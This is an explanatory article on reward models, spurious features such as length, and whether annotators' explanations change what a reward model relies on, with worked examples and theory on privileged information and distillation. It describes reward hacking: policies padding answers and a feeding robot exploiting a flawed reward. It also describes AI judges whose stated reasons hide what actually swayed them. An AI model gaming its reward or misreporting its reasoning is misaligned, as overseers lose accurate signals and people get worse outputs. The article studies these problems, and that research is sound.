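# Training reward models with explanations: do they change which features the model relies on?

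## Reward models, spurious features and explanations

A reward model scores the outputs of another model, called the policy, which learns to produce outputs that score well. Chatbot developers need a reward model because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, and people cannot read and mark every answer a chatbot produces during training. So people judge a sample of answers, the reward model learns to predict their judgments, and its predictions serve as the scores for training the policy. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Sometimes an AI system supplies the judgments instead of people.

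A policy trained with a reward model inherits that model's mistakes, and reward models often give credit for the wrong things, such as length, bold type or exclamation marks. One proposed remedy is to include people's reasons for their judgments in the training data. Researchers disagree about whether this changes what the reward model responds to or only helps it learn the same thing sooner.

### Learning from pairs

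Most reward models learn from pairs of responses because comparisons are easy for people to give. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a typical case, in which OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and each ranking gave a comparison for every pair of responses, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons. OpenAI trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed only about 73% of the time, so the labels were quite noisy.

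To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training then adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For one pair, the quantity to minimise is the Bradley–Terry loss:

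loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark." Answer B is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." Suppose the annotator picks A because B names three animals instead of two, and a half-trained reward model gives A an invented score of 1.12 and B an invented score of 0.32. The gap is 0.80, and σ(0.80) is 0.69, so the model gives A a 69% chance of winning. The loss on this pair is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator had picked B, the loss would have been 1.17. Training pushes the gap wider in proportion to the probability the model still gives the wrong outcome, which is 0.31 here and would be only 0.05 at a gap of 3.

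The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding five points to both would change nothing. This difference is the log odds, so a gap of 0.80 means odds of about 2.2 to 1. The zero point is arbitrary, and the InstructGPT team set it by shifting the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

The loss does not include the annotator's reason for a choice. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* that a comparison conveys at most one bit. Many different reasons could lead to the same choice.

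### Scalar and generative reward models

InstructGPT's reward model is a scalar reward model, which outputs one number per response without an explanation. Developers build this kind of model by taking a language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number.

A generative reward model keeps the ability to write, and it assesses the responses before giving its verdict. On the ocean question, one model trained by Mahan and colleagues wrote that B offered more detail but named three species, and it chose A. Some models combine the two designs by writing a critique and then outputting a number. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists this hybrid as a separate type.

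Generative reward models may write out their reasoning, but developers commonly train them on verdicts alone, which is called outcome-only training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, for instance, gave their model 1 point for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted answer. A correct verdict therefore earned the same reward whether the critique before it was sensible or poor.

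Written reasoning tends to raise accuracy but takes more computation. Wu and colleagues built an eight-billion-parameter model that can judge with or without written reasoning. It averaged 77.6 across three benchmarks when it gave its verdict in the first token (a token is a word or piece of a word) and 84.2 when it reasoned first, which can take hundreds of tokens. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model built on the same base model, averaged 83.2, but its developers used some 20 million annotated comparisons, while Wu and colleagues used 20,000. The two models differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison, and neither result involves human explanations. Still, two reward models can reach similar accuracy in very different ways, and accuracy alone will not reveal which features either of them uses.

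### Spurious features, reliance and reward hacking

Longer answers are often better because they have room for a missing step or a useful caveat, and people comparing two responses tend to pick the longer one somewhat more often than not. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured this preference on three datasets. Always guessing that the longer response won was right 55.7% of the time on WebGPT (general questions, with human judges), 59.6% on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and 63.1% on RLCD, a set of artificially generated dialogues.

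Length is a spurious feature in this sense because it correlates with preferred responses in the training data but is not why they are better. Whether to call it spurious depends on the task, since extra length sometimes carries extra information, as Singhal and colleagues concede. The problem is a reward model giving credit for the extra words themselves. Other features are more clearly spurious. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) includes paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type among the features that can raise a score. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) say that ordinary training on pairs struggles to separate preferences that depend on the prompt from artifacts unrelated to it, like length and format.

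A spurious feature in the data does no harm if the reward model ignores it. The harm depends on the model's reliance on the feature, which is how much the score changes when that feature changes and everything else is held fixed. In the ocean example, suppose the score is one point for following the instruction plus 0.04 points per word. Answer A follows the instruction in three words and gets 1.12. Answer B has eight words but doesn't follow the instruction, so it gets 0.32. The reward model ranks the pair correctly, even though its reliance on length is 0.04 points per word. Adding 25 words of filler to B would make the answer worse but raise its score to 1.32, above A's.

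Real reward models are not simple sums, and holding everything else fixed is hard with text, so researchers often report the correlation between score and length, which is weaker evidence of reliance on length. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments on WebGPT, that correlation was 0.72, even though the longer response had won only 55.7% of the comparisons. Length was thus much more closely tied to the scores than to the labels. The correlation is lower in newer models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.27 for two open eight-billion-parameter reward models. However, correlation overstates reliance on length wherever the longer answers really are better.

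An editing test comes closer. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators made small changes that improved a summary, and the researchers checked whether the reward model scored the improved version higher. Where the improvement also made the summary shorter, the model did so 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for human judges. (Better measures exist, and the dispute over explanations depends on them.)

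Reliance on a spurious feature becomes a serious problem once a policy trains against the reward model's scores, because the policy can raise its score by exploiting the model's errors instead of improving its outputs. This is called reward hacking. In the ocean example, the policy would learn to pad its answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) identifies exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form.

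When Singhal and colleagues trained a policy against the WebGPT reward model, its average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230 and its average score rose by 0.82. Among answers of similar length, the score rose by only 0.02, so about 2% of the gain came from something other than length. That share was higher on RLCD (27%) and Stack Exchange (53%). Simulated judges preferred the new WebGPT answers to the old ones 58% of the time, but they also preferred answers from a policy rewarded only for hitting a longer target length 56% of the time. The researchers caution that the judges may also have favoured length, so it is hard to say how much of the change was hacking and how much was improvement.

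The damage depends on how strongly the policy is optimised against the reward model. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that an objective can correlate well with task success until a system optimises it strongly. The summarisation researchers saw this correlation break down when they trained against their reward model. Light training improved the summaries, heavier training made them worse, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

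A better reward model can hardly ever rule out reward hacking in a strict sense. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot with three rooms to clean, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, but the true rewards are 1 and 2. They prove that, across all possible policies including randomised ones, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. They acknowledge that this standard is very demanding. In practice, we can only hope that explanations make a reward model harder to exploit, or make the exploits less harmful.

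### Privileged information and explanation supervision

Two research traditions bear on whether explanations help, and they do not study quite the same thing.

One of them studies privileged information, which is available during training but not when the trained model is used. Ordinary training data consist of inputs x with labels y. In 2009, Vapnik and Vashist proposed adding a third element, x*, that a teacher supplies for the training examples only. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which x is the image of a biopsy, y records whether the tissue is cancerous, and x* is an oncologist's written report on the image. After training, the classifier receives only the images.

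The other tradition starts from explanations. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, treat an explanation as whatever a person might offer when asked why a data point has its label. For reward models, an explanation is usually a rationale, a short statement of why one response is preferred to another, such as "B names three animals and the user asked for two." An annotator can also mark the passage or name the feature that decided the preference. Explanation supervision is any training that uses rationales, marked passages or named features in addition to preference labels.

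The oncologist's report is both privileged information and an explanation, and so is a rationale that developers use only during training. But plenty of privileged information explains nothing. *Transfer and Marginalize* (Collier, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) uses the annotator's identity. Knowing who gave each label lets the training process discount labels from a lazy annotator who answers at random, but it doesn't explain why one response is better than another.

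Not every explanation is privileged. Someone could write a critique of each new pair for the reward model to read in use as well as in training. Hase and Bansal think this is reasonable where a person is already supervising the system, but they warn that free-form explanations tend to give away the label, so an apparent improvement in the model may just reflect human labelling. For generative reward models, a human critique that guides training is privileged because it is unavailable when the model is in use, but the critique the model writes itself is not, because the model produces one every time.

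A general theorem about privileged information applies to any x* that meets its conditions, whether or not x* contains a reason, so it cannot show that the reasons caused any improvement.

### How an explanation can enter training

There are five main routes, and a training method can combine them.

- The explanation can be something to predict, as when Mahan and colleagues train a model to reproduce a written line of reasoning as well as the verdict and add the two losses together.
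- It can act as a constraint on the score: Hwang and colleagues convert the rationale into a direction in the model's internal representation and train the model so that differences along that direction account for the preference.
- It can be a source of edited examples, as in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, where a language model names the qualities that matter for a prompt and the training set gains pairs that differ in those qualities, along with tied pairs that differ mainly in irrelevant ones.
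- It can be an input that only a teacher sees, while a student without that input learns to match the teacher; in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) the two are a single network, run with and without the extra text.
- It can be a standard for grading the model's own reasons, as when Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, pay a generative reward model a bonus if its verdict is right and its main arguments match those of a human critic.

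Hase and Bansal earlier sorted the uses of explanations more coarsely, into targets, inputs and priors. A prior is anything other than the labels that favours some models over others. Predicting an explanation uses it as a target, while constraints and edited examples work as priors. Grading a model's reasons fits less neatly, because the model never has to reproduce the human critique word for word.

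### The question and three answers to it

There are three views on whether training a reward model with explanations, or other information it won't have in use, changes which features it relies on. Hwang and colleagues hold that reasons supply information the labels leave out, so the model comes to rely on different features and becomes harder to exploit. A second view, which draws on theory from Lopez-Paz and colleagues, is that such information mainly lets a model learn the same thing from fewer labels. A third, based largely on work by Hase and Bansal, is that the outcome depends on how the explanation is used in training.

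## The view that explanations change what the model relies on

The argument for this view is that a comparison gives very little information about why one response won, so many reward functions fit the same comparisons. Training tends to produce one that is easy to learn. Explanations rule out some of these functions, so a model trained with them can end up relying on different features.

### Why comparisons leave room for the wrong reward function

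Hwang and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to hold toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the annotator always prefers the large red box. A reward model can fit these labels perfectly by scoring boxes on colour alone. It may then score a small red box higher than a large blue one.

A label can carry at most one bit, and noise reduces that. If the InstructGPT contractors, who agreed 73% of the time, made independent mistakes, each was right about 84% of the time, and a label of that quality carries only about 0.36 bits. But more labels would not solve the robot's problem, because even a million further comparisons of large red boxes with small blue ones could not separate the effect of colour from that of size.

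*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. Some of the differences between them are harmless, such as adding five points to every score. But *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows that people's choices fully determine the best policy if they compare every possible pair of behaviours, see everything relevant and choose with exactly the noise that the Bradley–Terry formula assumes. So the argument for explanations depends on there being gaps in the comparisons. For example, a few comparisons of a large blue box with a small red one would have helped the robot as much as an explanation.

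Such gaps can badly degrade the policies trained against a reward model. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each. The models predicted held-out preferences with 93% to 98% accuracy. But policies trained against them succeeded 10% of the time at reaching a target, 60% at feeding a patient and 1% at scratching an itch, compared with 83%, 99% and 97% for policies trained on the true reward.

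In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in most examples, so moving it towards the back of the head usually also brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model rewarded the direction, and the robot learned to carry the spoon towards and even behind the patient's head. This policy scored 277 and the successful one scored 124, so the robot had learned what the reward model rewarded.

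Language models trained on the same data can also behave differently. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models on the same data for each task and model size, changing only the random seeds. Accuracy on held-out data barely differed, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both summaries and helpful dialogue. Some of those disagreements may have been between equally good responses, but that would less easily explain why the models' rankings drifted further apart as a policy was trained against one of them.

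### How training picks among the candidates

If the comparisons don't settle which reward function is right, the one the model learns depends partly on the language model it starts from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. For a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variations of "Freedom".

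In controlled experiments, Christian and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to narrow this kind of gap between reward models built on Gemma and Llama. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. One-word answers to grand questions are very different from ordinary preference data, but a policy's outputs also drift far from that data during training.

How easily a model can extract a feature also affects how much the model relies on it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). They built artificial datasets in which a core feature gave the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature was less reliable but amplified to make it easier to extract. Linear models were relatively unbiased.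 Adding one nonlinear layer produced a bias towards the shortcut, and adding more layers increased it. With enough amplification, networks relied more on the shortcut than on the core feature.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut becomes more available as its correlation with the true label rises.

Length is probably among the most available features of a text. Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently their reward models predicted each training pair and found that the models learned little from most pairs. The models' confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly followed length. The researchers then discarded pairs until longer and shorter responses were preferred equally often at each length difference. On the RLCD dialogues, the correlation between score and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT it disappeared, but accuracy dropped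 from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Discarding pairs also shrinks the dataset, which may explain some of that drop, but the WebGPT model still seems to have learned little besides length.

### What a reason adds

An annotator's reason gives information about which feature mattered to them, a question the comparisons leave open. If they might have had any of eight equally likely features in mind, naming one conveys three bits. Tien and colleagues supplied comparable information when they removed irrelevant inputs from the reward model for the reaching task, and the resulting policy improved drastically.

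The reason has to be specific, because "B is just better" doesn't rule out any feature the model might rely on. It also has to affect the score. Hwang and colleagues build it into the training loss, while other developers use reasons to create edited response pairs or train generative reward models to write reasons.

The explanation "B is more accurate" does not mention length, but that doesn't strictly imply that length was irrelevant. To rule length out, the developer must also assume that anything the annotator didn't mention did not matter.

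### Quality and length in a two-feature model

A small model shows the whole argument at work. Suppose a reward model sees only two numbers for each response and adds them up with weights:

r = w_q · quality + w_l · length

Suppose also that in every training pair the preferred response is better by some amount d and longer by the same amount d. The gap between the two scores is then (w_q + w_l) · d, and the Bradley–Terry loss becomes:

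loss = −log σ((w_q + w_l) · d)

The loss depends only on the sum of the weights. A model that scores only quality therefore has the same loss on every pair as a model that scores only length, and adding more pairs of this kind will never distinguish them.

Training repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Here the slope of the loss is the same for both weights, so if both start at zero, every update adds the same amount to each and they stay equal. If training stops when they add up to 1, each weight is 0.5.

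A response that is higher than its rival by 1 on quality but lower by 3 on length scores 1 lower overall, so the model gives it only a 27% chance of winning. If an explanation forces w_l, the weight on length, to zero, all the weight is on quality. The better response then scores 1 higher and has a 73% chance of winning.

| Weight on quality | Weight on length | Gap on a training pair with d = 1 | Gap for a response better by 1 but shorter by 3 |
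|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

The better response wins only if quality has more than three quarters of the total weight. An equal split is a mild case, because it assumes both features are equally easy to learn. If length enters the model on a scale twice as large, its weight grows twice as fast and each unit of length also counts double. Length then has four times the influence of quality, or 80% of the total.

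### The "Tell me why!" experiments

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested this situation at DeepMind with simulated agents in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*. An agent moved around a small grid containing four objects and earned a reward for walking onto the odd one out. During training, the right object differed from the other three in colour, shape and texture, so the agent could earn full reward by relying on any one of these features.

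At test time the researchers separated the features. One object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and another a unique texture, while the fourth had no unique feature. The agent's choice showed which feature it had come to rely on.

Some agents trained on rewards alone. Others received the same rewards but also had to predict a short explanation, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped", which always concerned the same feature. The explanations were privileged information, because the agents never received them as inputs and did not need them at test time.

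| Training | Chose by colour | Chose by shape | Chose by texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 55.4% | 24.2% | 15.4% |
| Explanations of that feature | 95.5% | 87.5% | 86.2% |

Without explanations, the agents favoured colour, the easiest feature to learn. Explanations of texture raised the share of choices based on texture from 15.4% to 86.2%, even though the rewards did not favour texture.

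In another experiment from the same work, on a related task without the perfect overlap of features, random explanations were useless, so the benefit did not come just from having something extra to predict. Giving agents the explanations as inputs didn't help either. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that an agent can easily ignore an input, whereas having to predict explanations shapes its internal representations.

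This result supports the view that explanations can change reliance, but perhaps not through the mechanism in the two-feature model. Nothing required the agents to act on the feature they were explaining, and all three features still fitted the rewards perfectly. More likely, learning to predict "horizontal-striped" made texture easier to extract, and so easier to use.

The setting also differs from that of a chatbot reward model. The agents chose actions instead of scoring text, and the explanations came from a template. The features were unusually well defined, since an object's texture is much easier to define than the quality of an answer. Each condition had only three training runs.

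In a follow-up, *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), agents learned only by imitating recorded expert behaviour. This is a little closer to reward modelling, since a reward model also learns from a fixed dataset. These agents also generalised according to the feature in their explanations.

### When quality and length sometimes come apart

Real datasets contain short good answers and long bad ones. Suppose differences in quality and length have a correlation ρ below 1, and annotators judge by quality alone. In some pairs, the better response is then the shorter one, and a model that rewards length will tend to predict those pairs badly. In the two-feature model, enough data drives w_l to zero without explanations.

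How much data is enough depends on ρ. A comparison reveals something about w_l only through the part of the length difference that quality does not predict, and that part makes up a share 1 − ρ² of the variation in length. If score gaps are small, so that the loss behaves roughly like that of a linear model, the number of labels needed for a given precision grows in proportion to:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

This comes to about 10 times as many labels at ρ = 0.95 as with no correlation, and about 50 times as many at ρ = 0.99. For example, with both features scaled to a standard deviation of 1, estimating w_l with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 1,600 comparisons when the features are uncorrelated, 16,400 at ρ = 0.95, and 80,400 at ρ = 0.99. The number grows without limit as ρ approaches 1, where labels alone cannot determine w_l.

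A reason that sets w_l to zero makes these extra labels unnecessary. The model would eventually have learned the same thing from them, so here an explanation saves labels. But a developer with 10,000 comparisons and a correlation of 0.99 would still see a real change in what the model relies on. For that developer, whether the explanation changes features or saves labels depends partly on whether anyone will ever collect the other 70,000 comparisons.

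Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added machine-written rationales to a method that trains a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The policy needed as little as a third of the data and was less prone to wordiness. The rationales may have steered it away from length, or they may have helped it learn the annotators' preferences sooner.

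A shortage of labels probably doesn't explain much of the length problem. In RLCD, the longer response won 63.1% of the time. If the labels matched quality without error and the differences in length and quality between responses both followed a bell curve, the correlation between those differences would be only 0.40, which would require just 19% more labels. Label noise hides some of the correlation, so the true value could be much higher. Still, experiments by Hermann and colleagues suggest that nonlinear models can rely on an easy feature even when the data separate it from a better one. If so, an explanation might help in a way that a modest number of extra labels would not.

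### When annotators favour length themselves

So far the annotators have judged by quality alone. Now suppose they give quality a weight of 0.7 and length a weight of 0.3. If one response is better by 1 but shorter by 3, they would pick it only 45% of the time. As the data grow, a reward model trained on their labels will approach the same weights and make the same mistake, so collecting more labels won't remove the bias.

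It can be hard to say whether a reward model's preference for longer responses is a bias, since users sometimes explicitly ask for them, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes.

Annotators' reasons might expose the bias, but only if the annotators know about it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts an experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. When explaining their choices, they cited differences that did not exist, and nobody mentioned position.

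Wu ran a related test on preference annotation. Fifty people compared chatbot answers and then explained their choices, but in 200 trials the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They missed 91% of these swaps. One participant chose an answer linking Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the "specific and accurate information" in the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet. Other explanations still matched the original choice, and some were too vague to match either answer. The experiment shows that people can give a plausible reason for a choice they did not make, but not that their usual reasons are false.

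AI annotators have the same problem. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six language models pairs of responses with made-up labels, such as a date of 1950 or 2025. On creative writing, swapping the two dates shifted Claude 3 Haiku's rate of choosing the first response by 71 percentage points, yet its written reasons never mentioned the dates. On factual questions, two of the models mentioned the dates 46% and 57% of the time, but their verdicts still shifted by more than 30 points. These are older models, and newer ones may do better.

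An inaccurate reason can still be useful as an instruction about what should count. If annotators say they judged by accuracy and the developer sets the weight on length, w_l, to zero, the reward model will ignore length even if it swayed the annotators. The explanations in "Tell me why!" also served as instructions, since all three features had earned the reward equally. But if annotators write "more thorough" whenever they pick the longer answer, a model trained on that reason may learn that thoroughness means length and so still reward longer answers.

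Annotators seem to cause more of the problem for some features than for others. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, and compared reward models' choices with people's. Across five features, including length, jargon and vagueness, the exaggerated feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices but −0.12 with people's.

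For lists, the models and people disagreed only about 15% of the time, and when only one response in a training pair had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, the models and people disagreed more than half the time. This suggests that the models are not just copying people's taste for jargon or vagueness, so honest reasons from annotators would have more to correct with those features than with lists.

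## The view that training-only information mainly speeds learning

The second view comes from research on classifiers, much of it older than today's reward models. In this research, extra information during training lets a model learn from fewer examples, but ordinary training would eventually have produced the same classifier.

Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, observe that a teacher in machine learning does little except supply correct answers, while human teachers also offer explanations, comments and comparisons. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, suggest that such teaching is why people seem to need far fewer examples than machines. Both papers study privileged information, written here as z instead of x*.

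### How SVM+ estimates difficulty

Vapnik and Vashist built their method, SVM+, on the support vector machine (SVM). An SVM draws a boundary between two classes and tries to leave a clear gap on either side of it. For an example with inputs x and a label y of +1 or −1, it computes a score f(x) = w · x + b and aims for y · f(x) to be at least 1. Real data rarely allow this for every example, so the SVM lets each one fall short by an amount called its slack:

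slack ξ = max(0, 1 − y · f(x))

An example on the correct side of the boundary with a score of 2 has no slack. With a score of 0.4 it has a slack of 0.6, and on the wrong side at 0.5 it has a slack of 1.5. Training minimises

½‖w‖² + C · (sum of the slacks)

where the first term favours a wide gap and C sets the price of slack.

Slack measures how hard an example is, but an ordinary SVM has to estimate the slacks along with the boundary. With 10,000 examples described by 50 numbers each, it estimates 51 numbers for the boundary and 10,000 slacks. Vapnik and Izmailov suspect these extra unknowns make it learn slowly.

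SVM+ predicts the slacks from the extra information instead:

ξ = w* · z + b*

If z consists of ten numbers, 11 unknowns replace the 10,000. Training finds this formula and the boundary together, and afterwards the developer keeps only the boundary. Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert (2014), in *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information*, interpret the method as focusing on easy examples and putting less emphasis on hard ones. For instance, a pathologist might write that a biopsy image shows abnormal cells "of unclear origin". Training would then adjust the boundary less to classify that image correctly.

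The extra information can be quite imprecise. *Privileged Information for Data Clustering* (Feyereisl and Aickelin, 2013) describes an experiment in which a poet's descriptions of digit images helped SVM+ more than higher-resolution versions of the images did.

However, SVM+ reduces each description to one number, the difficulty of the example. *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (Sharoni and Sabato, 2023) cites a proof that an SVM with a suitable weight on each training example can reproduce any SVM+ solution. Changing the weights can change which features a classifier relies on. For example, if a rationale shows that a short, good answer is an easy case, SVM+ makes no allowance for errors on it. But if the better answer is always longer by the same amount, as in the two-feature example, no choice of weights can separate quality from length.

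### From 1/√n to 1/n

The case for faster learning starts with two standard bounds on a classifier's error rate. Suppose first that some classifier in the set under consideration gets every training example right. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error rate of such a classifier on new examples is at most about

h / n

where n is the number of training examples and h is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of classifiers is (the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way). If no classifier gets everything right, the bound is about

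training error + √(h / n)

Vapnik and Izmailov point out that 320 examples in the first case give a bound of the same order as 100,000 in the second.

The rate is slow because mistake counts are noisy. A classifier with a 1% error rate will make at least one mistake on 300 examples about 95% of the time, so 300 examples are usually enough to tell it from a perfect one. But if the best classifier has a 30% error rate and a rival has a 31% error rate, it takes about 5,800 examples for the rival's observed error rate to exceed 30% about 95% of the time.

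If a teacher could supply the exact slacks of the best classifier, the learner would know how far each example should fall short, and the fast rate would return. Vapnik and Izmailov state the resulting bound as

error ≤ error of the best classifier + (a term of order h / n)

The first term is the same as it would be without a teacher. So the slacks help the learner approach the best classifier sooner, but they don't improve on that classifier.

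No real teacher knows the slacks, so the fast rate requires extra information that predicts them well with a simple formula. The formula must be simple because the VC dimension of the set of possible slack formulas, h*, is added to h in the bound. The learned formula must also approach the best formula in that set faster than 1/√n, which it usually doesn't. Vapnik and Izmailov offer only a "guess" that a really intelligent teacher can choose information that makes this happen. Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, add that the proofs cover only a particular kind of SVM.

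The condition on simplicity is stricter than early work suggested. In *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, Pechyony and Vapnik (2010) generalised the approach beyond SVMs and claimed that the VC dimensions of the two sets add up. Sharoni and Sabato showed that this is wrong by constructing two sets of dimension d whose combination has dimension 3d. They then studied a version in which z determines which training examples to ignore, and proved that its worst-case guarantee can beat that of ordinary training only if h* is at most about 2.25 times h.

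A short list of reason codes, such as "more accurate" or "followed the instruction", would be simple in this sense, but free text interpreted by a language model might not be. It is hard to say more about reward models, because a network with billions of parameters is so flexible that bounds of this type are useless at any realistic number of labels. Sharoni and Sabato also note that extra information might make a good classifier easier to compute, a possibility their analysis doesn't cover.

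### Generalised distillation

Lopez-Paz and colleagues, a group that included Vapnik, proposed a method that also works for neural networks. They call it generalised distillation. It uses the cross-entropy loss, which for a target t and a predicted probability q is

ℓ(t, q) = −t log q − (1 − t) log(1 − q)

For a target of 1 and a comparison between two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry loss. With only two possible labels, coded as 1 and 0, the method has three steps:

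1. Train a teacher f_t on the extra information. It minimises the average of ℓ(y, σ(f_t(z))), plus a penalty for complexity.
2. Compute the teacher's soft label for each training example, s = σ(f_t(z) / T). The temperature T controls how far the soft labels move towards 50%.
3. Train a student f_s on the ordinary inputs. It minimises the average of (1 − λ) · ℓ(y, σ(f_s(x))) + λ · ℓ(s, σ(f_s(x))), where λ sets how much the student imitates the teacher.

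In the ocean example, the annotator picked A, so the hard label is 1. Suppose the teacher reads the rationale "B names three animals and the user asked for two" and gives A a 95% chance of winning. At T = 1 the soft label is 0.95, and at T = 2 it is 0.81. With λ = 0.5 and T = 2, the student's two losses together have the same effect as a single target of 0.91, halfway between the soft label and the hard one. The student receives the soft label but never the rationale itself.

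That number can still greatly reduce how many labels are needed. Suppose annotators would prefer one response to another 80% of the time. Each hard label is a 1 or a 0, so estimating the 80% with a standard error of four percentage points takes 100 of them, while a good teacher can supply it directly.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues turn this into an argument about rates. They assume that the student would approach the best classifier at the slow rate of 1/√n if it learned alone, and that the teacher approaches it at 1/n, because z is a simpler description of the problem. They also assume that the student approaches the teacher at 1/n^α, with α between ½ and 1. The student's distance from the best classifier is at most its distance from the teacher plus the teacher's distance from the best classifier, so it shrinks at 1/n^α. If α were 0.75, and ignoring constants, the student would get as close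 with about 460 examples as it would with 10,000 if it learned alone.

The argument depends on α being greater than ½. Lopez-Paz and colleagues think it generally is, because soft labels contain more information than hard ones, but they don't prove it. Provodin and colleagues call this condition a strong requirement. They also analyze a linear model in which z is independent of x, and find that distillation makes the student's estimates slightly noisier than ordinary training does. An earlier analysis of the same model found a benefit, but in that analysis the teacher could also label additional examples.

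Lopez-Paz and colleagues themselves conclude that a teacher helps most when data are scarce.

### What the student learns in the limit

With enough data, the soft labels lead to the same place as the hard ones. To see why, take a teacher that receives both x and z, as in the version of the method that Provodin and colleagues test. Suppose it has learned the true probability p(y | x, z) that the first response wins. The student receives only x, so it has to give a single probability q for a given pair of responses, whatever reason an annotator might offer. If m is the average soft label for that pair, the student's average loss is

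−m log q − (1 − m) log(1 − q)

This is lowest when q = m. The average soft label is the teacher's probability averaged over the possible values of z, which is just the overall probability that the first response wins:

m = Σ p(y | x, z) · p(z | x) = p(y | x)

A model trained on hard labels has the same target, because a share p(y | x) of the labels for that pair are 1. Both losses therefore move the student towards the same probability, whatever the value of λ.

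For example, suppose 65% of annotators judge by accuracy and prefer response A 80% of the time, while the other 35% judge by whether the answer followed the instruction and prefer A 1% of the time. The teacher has the annotator's reason as input, so it predicts 80% or 1%. The student has no information about which kind of annotator it will face, so it learns to predict the average, 52%. It would have learned the same prediction from plain labels.

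The same reasoning applies to biases. If response length sways the annotators, an accurate teacher will reproduce that bias in its predictions and pass it on to the student.

This argument relies on four assumptions:

- There is unlimited data. With a few hundred examples, the soft labels can give a much better estimate of p(y | x) than the hard ones.
- The teacher is accurate. If its probabilities are wrong, the student will converge to the wrong average.
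- The temperature is 1. At T = 2, the teacher's 80% and 1% become 67% and 9%, which average to 47%, so the student now prefers the other response.
- The student is flexible enough to represent p(y | x). A simpler student would fall short of it, but its average loss would be the same with soft labels as with hard ones, so both would still favour the same compromise.

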